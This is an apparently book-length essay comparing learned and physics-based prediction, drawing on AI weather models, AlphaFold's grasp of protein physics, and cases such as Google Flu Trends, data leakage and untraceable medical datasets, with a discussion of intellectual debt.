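A learned forecaster is a network that turns the state of the whole atmosphere at one time into the state some hours later. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) write this as x(t + Δt) = NN(x(t)) in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, where x is the state, NN is the network and Δt is usually between 6 and 24 hours. The network is trained on pairs of successive states from about 40 years of records. To forecast further ahead, its output becomes the next input. A ten-day forecast takes 40 steps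 of six hours, whereas ICON, a physics-based German model, would need 6,000 steps even at the longest time step that Selz and Craig list in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* Once trained, a learned model can run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than a physics-based one.

In the example with two cells, a learner trained on days with the same wind would find that the eastern cell's next temperature is 0.64 times its current temperature plus 0.36 times its neighbour's, exactly as the equation gives. If the wind doubles, the equation changes the weights to 0.28 and 0.72. To make the same change, the learner needs the wind as an input and training examples with stronger wind.

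The 40 years of records also depend partly on the equations. No one has measured the temperature and wind at every point on Earth every hour since 1979, so most learned forecasters train on ERA5, a *reanalysis* by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts that reconstructs past weather by combining observations with a physics-based model. Suppose the model gives 12 degrees for a town, with a typical error of 1 degree, and a thermometer there reads 14, with a typical error of half a degree. If the two errors are independent, the best estimate is 13.6 degrees, which gives the thermometer four times as much weight as the model. The reanalysis also adjusts the surrounding area, including places without a thermometer, in ways that fit the model's physics.

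The model behind ERA5 solves equations in the tradition of Bjerknes and Richardson, using cells about 31 km across, according to Hassanzadeh and colleagues. A network trained on ERA5 therefore learns partly from those solutions. Most learned models also need a physics-based system to estimate the current weather before they can make a forecast. Researchers have begun to build models that work directly from observations, but comparing the best-known learned models with physics-based ones still mostly means comparing two ways of using physics.

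### How accurate the learned forecasts are

The European Centre began running its own learned model, AIFS, alongside its physics-based system in February 2025, and reported gains of up to 20% on some measures. A more demanding comparison uses *ensembles*, sets of forecasts meant to show the range of likely weather. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared the Centre's physics-based ensemble with two learned ones from Google, WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2, on temperatures near the ground over land in 2022.

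Their main measure is the average absolute error of the ensemble's members minus half the average difference between members, so lower scores are better. If two members forecast 20 and 24 degrees and the temperature is 24, the average error is 2. The average difference is also 2 (counting each member's zero difference from itself), so the score is 1. If both members had forecast 22, the score would have been 2. An ensemble therefore scores better when its spread includes the actual outcome. Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2 improved on the physics-based ensemble by 25% and WeatherGen by 17%.

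However, Wessel and colleagues also corrected the physics-based ensemble with a simple statistical formula fitted to its past errors at each location, which alone improved the forecast by 14%. Weather services routinely make such corrections, so more than half of the best learned model's advantage over the raw forecast may come from correcting errors that forecasters already know how to correct. The remaining advantage is large for a field that usually improves slowly.

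### Whether small errors grow as they should

A network can forecast well without representing how the atmosphere works, so researchers have also compared the two kinds of model on physical behaviour, including how small errors grow. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that no improvement in measurement could extend a detailed forecast beyond roughly two weeks, because very small errors grow very fast, starting at the scale of individual clouds and spreading to larger and larger weather systems. Selz and Craig call this the *butterfly effect*. If errors only doubled every day, however small they were, a starting measurement a thousand times more accurate would give about ten extra days of useful forecasts, and one a million times more accurate would give about twenty.

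Researchers tested six learned or partly learned models by starting each one from five nearly identical states, which differed by a thousandth of the usual uncertainty. In ICON with 2.5-km cells, the variance of the winds among the five forecasts grew about 100,000-fold in 12 hours, mostly where it was raining. Pangu-Weather, a model from Huawei, and Aurora, from Microsoft, showed none of this rapid growth. Some other models did, but the growth appeared almost everywhere instead of near rain. In two of them, it disappeared when the researchers switched from a graphics processor to an ordinary one. The growth in those two models was therefore numerical noise, since a real property of the atmosphere can't depend on the type of chip.

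After two days, when larger weather systems dominate error growth, all the models behaved much like ICON. The fault does little harm to present forecasts. Selz and Craig cite an estimate that the butterfly effect becomes dominant only when uncertainty in the starting state falls to about a tenth of its current level. But anyone using these models to estimate how far ahead the weather is predictable would get the wrong answer.

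Hassanzadeh and colleagues argue that this fault and the models' accuracy have the same cause. They trained networks to predict the past from the present, which should be nearly impossible for the atmosphere. Friction and mixing erase differences, so a calculation that runs backwards has to magnify them. If a temperature difference halves every hour, an error of 0.01 degrees grows to about 10 degrees after ten hours in reverse. Yet one of their networks made useful predictions up to 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future.

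To find out why, they used the Lorenz 96 equations, in which 8 slow variables interact with 256 fast ones. The slow variables represent large weather systems and the fast ones represent small disturbances. A network trained only on the slow variables, at widely spaced times, forecast them well, ran backwards successfully, and showed no butterfly effect. A network of the same design, trained on every variable at every time step, behaved much more like the equations. Its backward predictions soon blew up and its small errors grew quickly, but its forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse.

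Weather records, like the first network's data, leave out most small and fast processes. A network trained on them can learn the average effect of clouds on large weather systems without tracking each cloud, so it avoids the errors that quickly arise from tracking clouds slightly wrongly. In Herbert Simon's terms, the network treats the atmosphere as nearly decomposable. This approximation is very good for about a week, although the butterfly effect means that the atmosphere isn't nearly decomposable, at least over long periods.

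They found a similar trade-off in Pangu-Weather, which consists of four networks with different time steps. The 24-hour version's forecasts were useful for 9.3 days but showed no butterfly effect, while the one-hour version showed something like it but was useful for only 2 days. This is weaker evidence, because the one-hour version takes 24 times as many steps and makes a new error at each one. In Lorenz 96, networks trained only on the slow variables mostly kept the first network's behaviour even with the shortest step, so the missing variables must matter too.

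The less physical network is better by Breiman's standard of accuracy on new cases, as the network without forces was for planetary orbits. Here it is better because the forecaster asked only about the large weather systems.

### Record-breaking heat

Extreme weather is dangerous and rare in the training data. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) collected every case in 2020 when the temperature or wind at a place on land broke its 1979–2017 record for that month. They found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, counting each grid cell and time separately. The European Centre's single high-resolution physics-based forecast had smaller errors on these cases than the learned models GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi at almost every forecast range. The learned models usually did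 better on ordinary weather.

The learned models forecast too few heat records and underestimated the temperatures of those records. The underestimate grew almost in proportion to the margin by which a record was broken. Zhang and colleagues took this as a sign that the models' forecasts have something like a ceiling near the most extreme values in their training data. That would be the same fault as in the falling-body example, where the straight line fell short at six seconds.

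But a good forecast of the average can look much the same. Suppose the record is 38 degrees and there is a 20% chance of 40 degrees and an 80% chance of 34. Even if it has learned these chances perfectly, a network trained to minimise squared error should forecast the average, 35.2 degrees, which is below the record. A single physics-based run simulates one possible outcome, so it might forecast 40 degrees one time in five. If a researcher looks only at days when the temperature reached 40, the network seems to have failed every time, and the physics-based model's false forecasts of 40 aren't counted. Statisticians call this the *forecaster's dilemma*, because a forecaster can do well on such a test by predicting disasters too often.

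Zhang and colleagues knew about this problem and tried to avoid it with other tests, including one on the cases where the forecast itself broke the record. The physics-based model still did better. In *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026), Biegert, the same Zhang and colleagues then looked more closely at the false alarms. Their results for forecasts of heat records in 2022, made one to ten days ahead, were as follows.

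| Model | Records it missed | Forecast records that were false alarms | Forecast records for each real one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics-based single forecast | 47% | 65% | 1.52 |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 0.38 |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 0.37 |

The physics-based forecast correctly predicted the most records, but it predicted about 50% more records than occurred. It scored best when Biegert and colleagues counted only the days when records occurred. When they used a score that also counted false alarms, the learned models did better at longer ranges. This second score penalises a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss of the same size, so it isn't neutral either. A city deciding whether to open cooling centres would probably want misses penalised more heavily. After the team corrected for each model's tendency to predict too many or too few extremes,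 the forecasts contained about the same amount of information.

Ensembles largely avoid the dilemma, because they can give a 20% chance of a record without choosing between 35.2 and 40 degrees. Wessel and colleagues found that WeatherNext 2 estimated the probability of record heat three days ahead 24% better than the physics-based ensemble, on a score that compares each probability with what happened. Between 39% and 45% of the heat records were hotter than every member of the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2. WeatherNext 2 had 64 members rather than 50, but that can explain only a little of the difference. The simple statistical correction reduced the physics-based ensemble's misses just as much, but the corrected ensemble overestimated how often records would occur.

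The result depends on which reconstruction of the weather researchers treat as true. Wessel and colleagues had first used the European Centre's estimate of conditions at the start of each forecast, which resembles the data used to finish training the two learned models. That estimate contained 795,818 heat records for 2022 and ERA5 contained 622,799, but only 317,268 were in both. The learned models lost most of their advantage when judged against ERA5, and three days ahead they did worse than the physics-based ensemble at estimating the probability of a record. Wessel and colleagues therefore checked the forecasts against measurements from 5,778 weather stations. WeatherNext 2 again did better than the physics-based ensemble, by 10% at three days and 19% at three and a half days, but even the learned ensembles missed about half of the records.

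The claim that physics-based models are better at forecasting record heat therefore doesn't seem to hold for the newest ensembles, at least in the one year that Wessel and colleagues studied. They acknowledge that this doesn't show that the learned models can extrapolate. A record for January in one town may be an ordinary temperature for March, or for a town further south, and the training data include plenty of examples of both.

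### Storms stronger than any in the training data

A cleaner way to test extrapolation is to remove the extremes before training. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) did this with FourCastNet, a learned model, in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* A "gray swan" is an event that is physically possible but so rare that it doesn't appear in the records. The researchers measured a storm's strength by its sea-level air pressure, which is lower at the centre of stronger storms.

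1. They trained one version on all the ERA5 data from 1979 to 2015.
2. They trained a second version after removing every moment at which the pressure anywhere in the tropics was below 988 hectopascals. This took out roughly all the tropical storms of Category 3 to 5, the strongest three of five categories.
3. They trained a third version with the same amount of data removed at random but all the strong storms kept, to check whether a smaller data set alone would do any harm.
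4. They trained each version five times from different random starting weights, then tested them all on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023, whose pressure fell below 970.

All three versions forecast ordinary weather about equally well. The first and third also forecast the strong storms fairly well, though they somewhat underestimated their strength. In the second version's forecasts, storms strengthened until their pressure fell to about 988 hPa, then almost stopped strengthening and barely went below 980 hPa. When it started from a storm that was already stronger than any in its training data, it predicted that the storm would weaken. A few of its forecasts reached 970 hPa, but only because the calculation had become unstable.

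Someone using the second version would have had no warning of this, because its overall accuracy was normal and it predicted the storms' paths well. Yet it forecast a moderate Category 3 storm when a devastating one was coming. Physics-based models also make errors with strong storms, but their equations don't contain a number that depends on the strongest storm on record.

The network could, however, generalise from one region to another. Sun and colleagues trained further versions on data that left out strong storms from only the North Atlantic or only the western Pacific. These did much better on strong storms in the missing region than the version that had seen none anywhere, even though the network's inputs identify the region. Strong storms outside the tropics didn't help, although their pressure can be just as low, because different processes drive them. Whether a similar event has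 happened somewhere therefore matters more than whether it has happened in the same region. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* examines generalisation across regions using Dubai's unprecedented rainfall in 2024, which GraphCast had predicted well.

They also checked one physical relationship directly. Above the lowest layer of air, the winds circling a tropical storm should nearly satisfy g ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV. Here Z is the height at which the air has a given pressure, r is the distance from the storm's centre, V is the wind speed, g is the acceleration due to gravity, and f measures the effect of the Earth's rotation. For a wind of 60 metres per second 50 km from the centre, with f at 0.00005 per second, the two terms on the right are 0.072 and 0.003. Dividing their sum by g gives an expected rise in Z of about 7.7 metres per kilometre.

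ERA5 satisfied this balance at all distances, because a physics-based model had produced it. Both versions of FourCastNet, the one trained on all the data and the one trained without strong storms, produced forecasts that broke the balance within about 200 km of the centre. The first version still forecast strong storms fairly well, so breaking the balance can't be the whole reason the second version failed. The network had evidently learned many consequences of the physics from ERA5 without learning the law that connects them.

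Newer systems are much better at tropical storms. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026), a study of 178 storms, found that two learned ensembles in operational use improved on the physics-based one by a larger percentage near storms than globally. Google's WeatherNext Cyclones, which has issued live forecasts since June 2025, trained on a database of storms as well as on global weather. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* reports that it predicts a storm's path a day further ahead than the best global models at the same accuracy, and predicts strength better than a specialised physics-based model with a far finer grid. Both results are consistent with the FourCastNet experiment, since these systems' training data included strong storms. Rare behaviour could still cause errors. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025)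 reports that Pangu-Weather beat physics-based models on storm paths overall but did worse on the few storms that turned suddenly, such as Typhoon Khanun in 2023.

### Keeping some of the equations

Forecasters can combine physical equations with learned networks. NeuralGCM, a model from Google, solves the standard equations for the large movements of the air and uses a network for processes inside each grid cell, such as clouds, radiation and rain. Ordinary models use their least reliable rules for these processes. Google's researchers trained the network together with the equations on five-day forecasts, so that it learned to work with the winds the equations produce.

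This division of the problem is sensible because people state what they can and leave the rest to a learner. But it doesn't preserve all the physics. NeuralGCM had no butterfly effect in Selz and Craig's test, apart from numerical noise on graphics processors. Even with equations around its network, it also doesn't extrapolate to a substantially different climate, as its developers reported in 2024. The network that Rasp and colleagues had put into a climate model had much the same limitation.

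The statistical correction that Wessel and colleagues applied is a simpler hybrid, with only six fitted numbers for each place and forecast range, all of which a meteorologist can interpret. It did as well as the learned ensembles on missed heat records but worse on the study's overall measure, perhaps because it treats every place separately.

### Folding as a physical problem

A protein is a chain built from 20 common kinds of amino acid, and it usually works only after folding into a particular shape. The biochemist Christian Anfinsen showed that the chain alone can determine the shape. He unfolded the enzyme ribonuclease and broke the four chemical bridges that hold its folds together. When he restored normal conditions, the enzyme folded again and recovered nearly all its activity. The bridges join eight amino acids, which can pair up in 7 × 5 × 3 = 105 ways, so chance would have produced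 the right arrangement less than 1% of the time.

Anfinsen concluded that a protein's natural shape is the one with the lowest free energy in its normal surroundings. Free energy accounts for heat and disorder as well as the forces between atoms. This gives the problem an explicit formulation. Scientists write the energy as a sum in which each pair of atoms contributes terms like A/r¹² − B/r⁶ + Cq₁q₂/r, where r is the distance between the atoms, q₁ and q₂ are their charges, and A, B and C are constants. The first term keeps atoms from overlapping, the second draws them weakly together, and the third is the electric force. Further terms cover the chemical bonds and the surrounding water.

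In 1969 Cyrus Levinthal pointed out that a protein can't find its shape by trying every possibility. If each of 100 amino acids could take just three positions, there would be 3¹⁰⁰ shapes, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷. Trying them all at ten trillion a second would take more than 10²⁷ years, but many proteins fold in less than a second. From this mismatch, now known as Levinthal's paradox, he inferred that folding follows particular routes. If each amino acid clicked into its correct position independently, like the dials on Simon's defective safe, the protein would need at most 300 trials. Real amino acids affect one another, so folding lies somewhere between Simon's two safes.

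Scientists can avoid the search by simulating the forces and letting the chain move. In 2011 a group led by David Shaw used a purpose-built supercomputer to fold 12 small proteins this way, each 10 to 80 amino acids long. The simulations covered up to about a millisecond, which takes some 400 billion steps of 2.5 femtoseconds (millionths of a billionth of a second). They generally reached shapes close to those measured in experiments. So the physical formulation works for some proteins, but most are larger and fold more slowly, and simulating them takes an enormous amount of computation.

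### How AlphaFold 2 predicts a shape

AlphaFold 2, a network from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's structure without simulating how the chain folds. It relies on the sequences of related proteins in other organisms, which the physical formulation leaves out. Suppose two amino acids touch in the folded protein. If a mutation makes one of them larger, the protein may stop working unless another mutation makes the other smaller. The two positions therefore tend to change together across thousands of related proteins, which suggests that they are close in the folded protein even if they are far apart along the chain.

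1. A program searches databases for related sequences and lines them up. It can also supply the known shapes of similar proteins.
2. The network passes information back and forth between this alignment and a table with an entry for every pair of positions in the chain.
3. It updates each pair using other pairs that share a position with it, because distances have to be consistent. If A is 5 units from B and B is 6 from C, A can't be more than 11 from C. DeepMind's researchers worked this out and designed the network around it.
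4. A final part of the network turns the table into positions in space. The whole process then repeats several times, starting from the previous answer.

AlphaFold 2 was trained on protein shapes that experimenters had determined over half a century. Public archives held about 170,000 of them. In 2020 it entered CASP, a regular contest in which teams predict shapes that experimenters have found but not yet published. Its typical error in the position of the protein chain was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of an atom, compared with 2.8 for the next best method. AlphaFold 2 used a standard physical energy function only to adjust details at the end, and this didn't make the predictions measurably more accurate.

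In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King (2026) calls this a qualitative advance and says the public database of AlphaFold predictions now covers more than 200 million proteins. AlphaFold 3, from 2024, also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, drugs and other molecules. King adds that people still choose the problem, the data and the measure of success for systems like these.

AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's final shape, but it doesn't explain how the protein folds, how long folding takes, or why a mutation might make the chain get stuck. Its intermediate structures are steps in a calculation, and there is no reason to expect a real chain to pass through them. AlphaFold 2 also relies on related sequences, which a real chain doesn't need in order to fold, and it becomes much less accurate when a search finds fewer than about 30 of them. Shaw's simulations do show the folding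 route step by step, but only for a handful of proteins.

### Whether AlphaFold learned the forces

Even so, the network might have learned something equivalent to the energy function. In 2022, James Roney and Sergey Ovchinnikov tested this by giving AlphaFold 2 a protein's own sequence and a candidate shape, without the related sequences, and recording the network's confidence in its answer. Ranking the candidates by this confidence was more accurate than using the best methods designed for the purpose. Roney and Ovchinnikov suggested that AlphaFold 2 has learned an approximate energy function and normally uses the related sequences to find where to search for its lowest point.

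Their test shows that the network can recognise a good shape without evolutionary data. It could do that by having learned an energy function, or by having learned what known proteins tend to look like. Proteins that switch between two stable shapes help distinguish these explanations, because an energy function should give both shapes a low energy. Devlina Chakravarty and Lauren Porter tried AlphaFold 2 on 98 such proteins in 2022, and 94% of its predictions matched one of the known shapes but not the other.

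In 2024 they and their colleagues made a far more thorough attempt, using over 280,000 predictions from several versions of AlphaFold 2 and 3. They found both shapes for 35% of the proteins that had probably been in the training data. For seven proteins that hadn't, they succeeded with only one, after about 280,000 more predictions. AlphaFold 2's confidence also didn't distinguish high-energy shapes from low-energy ones. Seven proteins is a small sample, but together these results suggest that what the network learned works for choosing among the shapes of a typical protein and isn't a general account of the forces.

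Matthew Masters and colleagues ran a more direct experiment in 2025 with AlphaFold 3 and three similar models. They started with a protein that holds ATP, the molecule that cells use to carry energy, in a pocket on its surface. First they replaced the amino acids lining the pocket with glycine, the smallest amino acid, which removes most of what holds the ATP. Then they replaced them with phenylalanine, a bulky amino acid that largely fills the pocket. The models still mostly placed ATP in the same location, sometimes with overlapping atoms. An energy function with a 1/r¹² term would have ruled out those overlaps.

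FourCastNet made a similar mistake with strong storms. Both networks returned answers close to their training examples when the physics required something else. In both cases, researchers exposed the fault by changing one thing whose effect they already understood.

### What AlphaFold says about Marr's guess

Marr suggested that protein folding probably has only a Type 2 theory, meaning that the interaction of its many processes is its own simplest description. AlphaFold 2 can seem to confirm this. Scientists spent decades looking for simple rules that lead from a protein's sequence to its shape, but a network with millions of parameters that no one can summarise finally worked.

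However, Marr was asking how a chain reaches its shape through its own interactions, whereas AlphaFold 2 predicts the shape from a family of related sequences and a library of known shapes. This is an easier problem because evolution has left clues in the sequences. The harder problem may still have a simple theory, even though the easier one has a complicated solution. Training can also miss a simple solution, as it did with Wolfram's grids.

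Anfinsen's hypothesis doesn't refute Marr either. It states only a goal, like "take the opponent's king" in chess. Shaw's simulations continue the brute-force work that Marr found most promising. They work, but they don't prove that a shorter account is impossible. Physicists have proposed that proteins evolved so that most of their interactions favour the final shape, which would explain in general terms why folding is fast. If so, part of Marr's problem may have a fairly simple theory even though the details of how each protein folds don't. His guess remains plausible, and AlphaFold adds very little evidence either way.

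A complicated learned solution can exist alongside a short theory, as with the falling body. Pangu-Weather has about 260 million parameters, but Bjerknes had listed the equations for the weather more than a century earlier.

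## Failures in use and the debt of unexplained answers

Weather forecasters can compare a learned model with equations that predate it. Most people who use learned predictions have no such equations, and they may find out what a prediction depended on only when it goes wrong. A famous example is Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu levels in the United States from Google searches.

### Google Flu Trends

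The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) reports what share of visits to doctors are for flu-like illness, but its figures arrive one or two weeks late. Google wanted estimates within about a day. Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues (2009), in *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*, describe how they produced them:

1. They took the 50 million most common searches and worked out each one's share of all searches in each state, week by week.
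2. They tested every search separately to see how well it tracked the CDC's figures in nine regions over 128 weeks. This meant fitting 450 million small models.
3. They ranked the searches by fit and combined the top 45, because that number gave the best match to data they had held back.
4. They fitted one formula, logit(P) = β₀ + β₁ logit(Q). P is the share of visits that are for flu-like illness, Q is the 45 searches' share of all searches, and logit(P) means ln(P/(1 − P)).

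They described the selection as "requiring no prior knowledge about influenza". Their estimates for 42 further weeks had an average correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's figures, where 1 is perfect. The model was excellent by Breiman's standard of accuracy on new cases.

However, if each search has a one-in-a-million chance of fitting the figures by luck, about 50 out of 50 million will do so. Google's team made such luck less likely by requiring a good fit in all nine regions, but this didn't rule out searches that simply rise in winter, which all nine regions share. The top 100 searches included "high school basketball", and "oscar nominations" was 81st. In their 2014 analysis of the failure, the political scientist David Lazer and colleagues describe the developers as weeding such terms out, though by Google's own account the automatic cut-off at 45 excluded them. The 45 still included searches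 for cold remedies, and colds are also more common in winter. The 42 test weeks couldn't separate flu from winter, because flu came in winter that year too. In 2009 Flu Trends missed swine flu, a new strain that spread outside the usual season.

Google revised the model that year, and it later began to overestimate instead. Lazer and colleagues found that its estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from late August 2011. They were more than 50% too high in the 2011–12 season and, at one point in the next season, more than double the CDC's figure. Projecting the CDC's delayed figures forward gave an average error about a third smaller than Google's.

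The usual explanation for the errors was that alarming news stories made healthy people search for flu. Lazer and colleagues doubt this, since the errors lasted two years and earlier scares had not caused similar ones. They put more weight on changes to the search engine. Google said in June 2011 that it had started suggesting additional searches, and in February 2012 that it was showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as fever. Searches for flu treatments, and for how to tell flu from a cold, rose and fell with the model's errors. This evidence is circumstantial because Google never published the 45 searches the model used.

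Such a change could make the formula's estimate wrong. Suppose 2% of people have flu and half of them search for it, while 0.5% of healthy people also search for it. Then 1.49% of the population is searching. If new suggestions double the rate among healthy people, the figure rises to 1.98%. With β₁ equal to 1, the estimate of flu rises by about a third, though nobody else has fallen ill.

Flu Trends failed even though its formula fits on one line and has only two fitted numbers. Nobody had stated why people search for flu, so nobody knew which changes would break the formula. Ginsberg and colleagues did warn that an event such as a drug recall could cause a false alarm, and that their system shouldn't replace ordinary surveillance. Search data remained useful. Lazer's team more than halved the error of Flu Trends by combining it with the CDC's delayed figures, and Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues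 stressed in *Twitter* (2014), a reply to critics, that Flu Trends' problems aren't inherent in work with big data. *Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO* reports a further large improvement from a model that combines searches with past flu levels.

### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

A project in the mid-1990s tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. The most accurate models were neural networks. The project also tried a method that learns readable rules, and one rule it learned was that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying.

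Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, explain that the rule linking asthma to a lower risk of death was true of the records. Doctors usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Suppose 20% of them would die at home and 5% in intensive care, compared with 11% of other patients. If they all go to intensive care, the records show only the 5%. A hospital that used this figure to decide whom to send home would take away the treatment that kept it low. The same model can still be right for other purposes, and Caruana (2022) considers it a good model for health insurers, who only need to know what usually happens.

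The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the pattern too. They knew several ways to correct it, such as retraining without the asthma patients, but they worried more about errors they hadn't found. For example, if pregnant women also got especially good care, a network might recommend sending them home. They therefore chose logistic regression, a less accurate model whose weights people could read and change. The networks never made decisions about real patients, so the researchers prevented this failure.

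Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the records with a model that was both accurate and readable. It has this form:

log-odds of death = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Each fⱼ is a curve for one fact about the patient, such as age, and each fᵢⱼ covers a pair of facts. The pneumonia model had 46 single terms and 10 pairs, and a doctor can look at a graph of each. The contributions add up. If a patient starts at the average risk of about 10%, a term that contributes +1 raises the risk to 23%.

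The graphs showed the asthma pattern again, and also showed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered the predicted risk, which nobody on the earlier project had noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect the cause is again earlier or more aggressive care. Another graph showed that no patient had a recorded heart rate between 40 and 120, apparently because someone had entered every normal rate as zero.

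A doctor can correct the asthma term by redrawing its graph, but the records contain too little about asthma patients who went without intensive care to show where to draw it. The graph also doesn't show why it has that shape. People recognised the mistake because they already knew that asthma is dangerous for someone with pneumonia, but they might have taken a similar mistake about an unfamiliar blood test for a discovery.

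### When the test gives away the answers

The asthma pattern would have passed any test on held-back patients from the same hospitals, because their doctors treated them in the same way. In other cases the test itself is faulty. *Leakage* is a false relationship between a model's inputs and the right answers that comes from how researchers collected or prepared the data. It makes the model look more accurate than it will be in use. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, sort its causes into three groups:

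- The training and test cases aren't properly separate. For instance, the same case may appear in both.
- The model uses an input that it shouldn't have. One study predicted high blood pressure from facts that included whether the patient took drugs for high blood pressure.
- The test cases differ from those the claim is about. Researchers may claim to predict mutations in new patients but test the model on new images of old ones.

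Kapoor and Narayanan found 12 papers on predicting civil wars that had a proper test and complete code and data. Four claimed that complex learned models were much better than logistic regression, and only those four had leakage.

In some of them, the leak came from filling in missing data. Suppose a country's economic growth is missing for a year in which war broke out. A program can estimate the figure from similar years, and if it also uses the column that records wars, it will tend to enter a figure typical of wartime. When the program fills in the test cases together with the training cases, each estimate can partly reveal whether war broke out, which is what the model is supposed to predict.

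The papers measured accuracy by the AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen case where war broke out than to one where it didn't. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. In one paper, the complex model's lead over logistic regression fell from 0.14 to 0.01 once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the error. In the other three, the lead disappeared. Leakage had affected the logistic regressions as well, but the complex models benefited more from it.

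None of these errors was visible in the papers, and Kapoor and Narayanan found them only by going through the code. This is a problem for anyone who follows Breiman, because if accuracy on held-back cases is the only evidence for a model, a faulty test leaves no evidence. The formula for a falling body has other support, including its success on other planets.

### Data that nobody can trace

Alexander Gibson, a doctoral student in Australia, was looking for medical data on Kaggle, a website where people share data sets and compete to build models. According to Retraction Watch's *‘Comically bad’ datasets used to train clinical models for stroke and diabetes* (2026), he could find no information about where the data had come from. He and his colleagues then studied two popular data sets, one on stroke and one on diabetes. Neither had any record of when, where, why or how it was collected.

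QUT (2026), the university in Queensland where Gibson works, reports that 125 peer-reviewed studies had used the datasets. The Medical Republic's *AI stroke, diabetes tools built on dodgy datasets* says that doctors had probably used three of the resulting models in practice and that a patent for a medical device cited one. Researchers had built another 11 into tools for computers or phones, including two stroke calculators that were still online.

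Nobody has shown that these predictions are wrong or have harmed a patient. But there is no way to confirm that the data describe real patients, and testing the model on held-back rows of the same table can't confirm it either. A readable model trained on that table would be no more trustworthy, so opacity isn't the cause of the problem.

The data also gained authority by being popular. Retraction Watch's *Kaggle removes problematic stroke dataset for copyright infringement* (2026) describes a preprint from July that justified using the stroke data set by calling it "widely adopted". As evidence, the preprint said that more than 100 articles had used the data, a count taken from work by Gibson's colleague Adrian Barnett that had criticised the data set as unreliable.

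### How often predictions fail this way

Each of these cases came to light because someone looked for an error. They show how a prediction can fail but not how often, just as accident reports alone can't show how safe flying is.

Even the longest list has this problem. Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, maintained by Kapoor and Narayanan, covered 648 affected papers in 30 fields when its table was last updated in May 2024, up from 294 papers in 17 fields in their 2023 article. They described the earlier count as a lower bound, not a systematic sample. Some of the reviews behind the list give a rate, ranging from 18 of 122 papers in one review of brain imaging to all 17 in a review of satellite imaging. Most of the fields are medical, but Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that this is because medical researchers look harder for mistakes, as they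 write in AI as Normal Technology's *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*. Barnett's team plans to audit 100 Kaggle data sets, which should show more clearly how common untraceable data are.

The cases also don't show that formulated models fail less often. One of the 12 papers on civil war reported that a model with inputs chosen on theoretical grounds beat simpler alternatives. The test data contained only 11 outbreaks of war. The model's AUC was 0.85, but the plausible range ran from 0.66 to 0.95, and Kapoor and Narayanan found no significant advantage over the alternatives. To find out which kind of model fails less often, researchers would have to run both on the same cases and count every error, as meteorologists did for record heat.

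### Intellectual debt

The legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain argues that unexplained predictions carry a cost even while they are correct. He compares machine learning to drug discovery, in which companies test one substance after another and may sell what works without knowing why. The leaflet for modafinil, a drug that keeps people awake, says that its mechanism is unknown. On Zittrain's dating, chemists discovered aspirin in 1897 and an explanation of how it works followed in 1995. He calls this kind of gap *intellectual debt*, because people enjoy the answer now and still owe the explanation. (Others would date the explanation earlier. In 1971 the pharmacologist John Vane showed that aspirin stops the body from making prostaglandins, which contribute to pain and inflammation. Later work showed in detail how it does so.)

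Zittrain thinks such a debt is often worth taking on, and that it would be silly to refuse a life-saving drug because nobody can explain it. But he worries that without an explanation, people can't tell how a system will handle unusual cases. Students at MIT changed a photograph of a cat so slightly that a person would see no difference, and Google's image classifier labelled it guacamole. Unusual cases can also arise without anyone trying to cause them. Researchers at the University of Warwick reported in 2026 that many systems for detecting features of cancer in microscope images may rely on shortcuts. ICT&health's *AI cancer prediction models may rely on visual shortcuts* gives the example of a system meant to detect mutations in the BRAF gene, which may rely on something else that tends to accompany them. Accuracy often fell where such correlations were missing, according to Oncology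 News' *Are AI pathology tools seeing real biology*.

Zittrain also worries about how unexplained answers interact. Twenty drugs form 190 pairs but more than a million possible combinations, so nobody can test them all. Knowing how the drugs work reduces the problem. Aspirin and warfarin both interfere with blood clotting, though in different ways, so a doctor can expect dangerous bleeding from the two together. If nobody knew how either drug worked, doctors would discover the danger only after patients bled.

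Zittrain's own example of interference is a textbook about flies that two sellers listed on Amazon. Each day one seller set its price at 99.83% of the other's, while the other set its price at 127.059% of the first seller's. Together these rules raised both prices by about 27% a day. At that rate a price of $50 would pass $1.7 million in 44 days, and the book did reach about that price. As he says, this surely involved no sophisticated machine learning. But I think the example shows something slightly different from what he wants it to show, because both rules were explicit. Each seller could have explained its own rule, and the trouble came from how the two rules combined. Explaining every system separately would therefore not be enough to prevent such failures.

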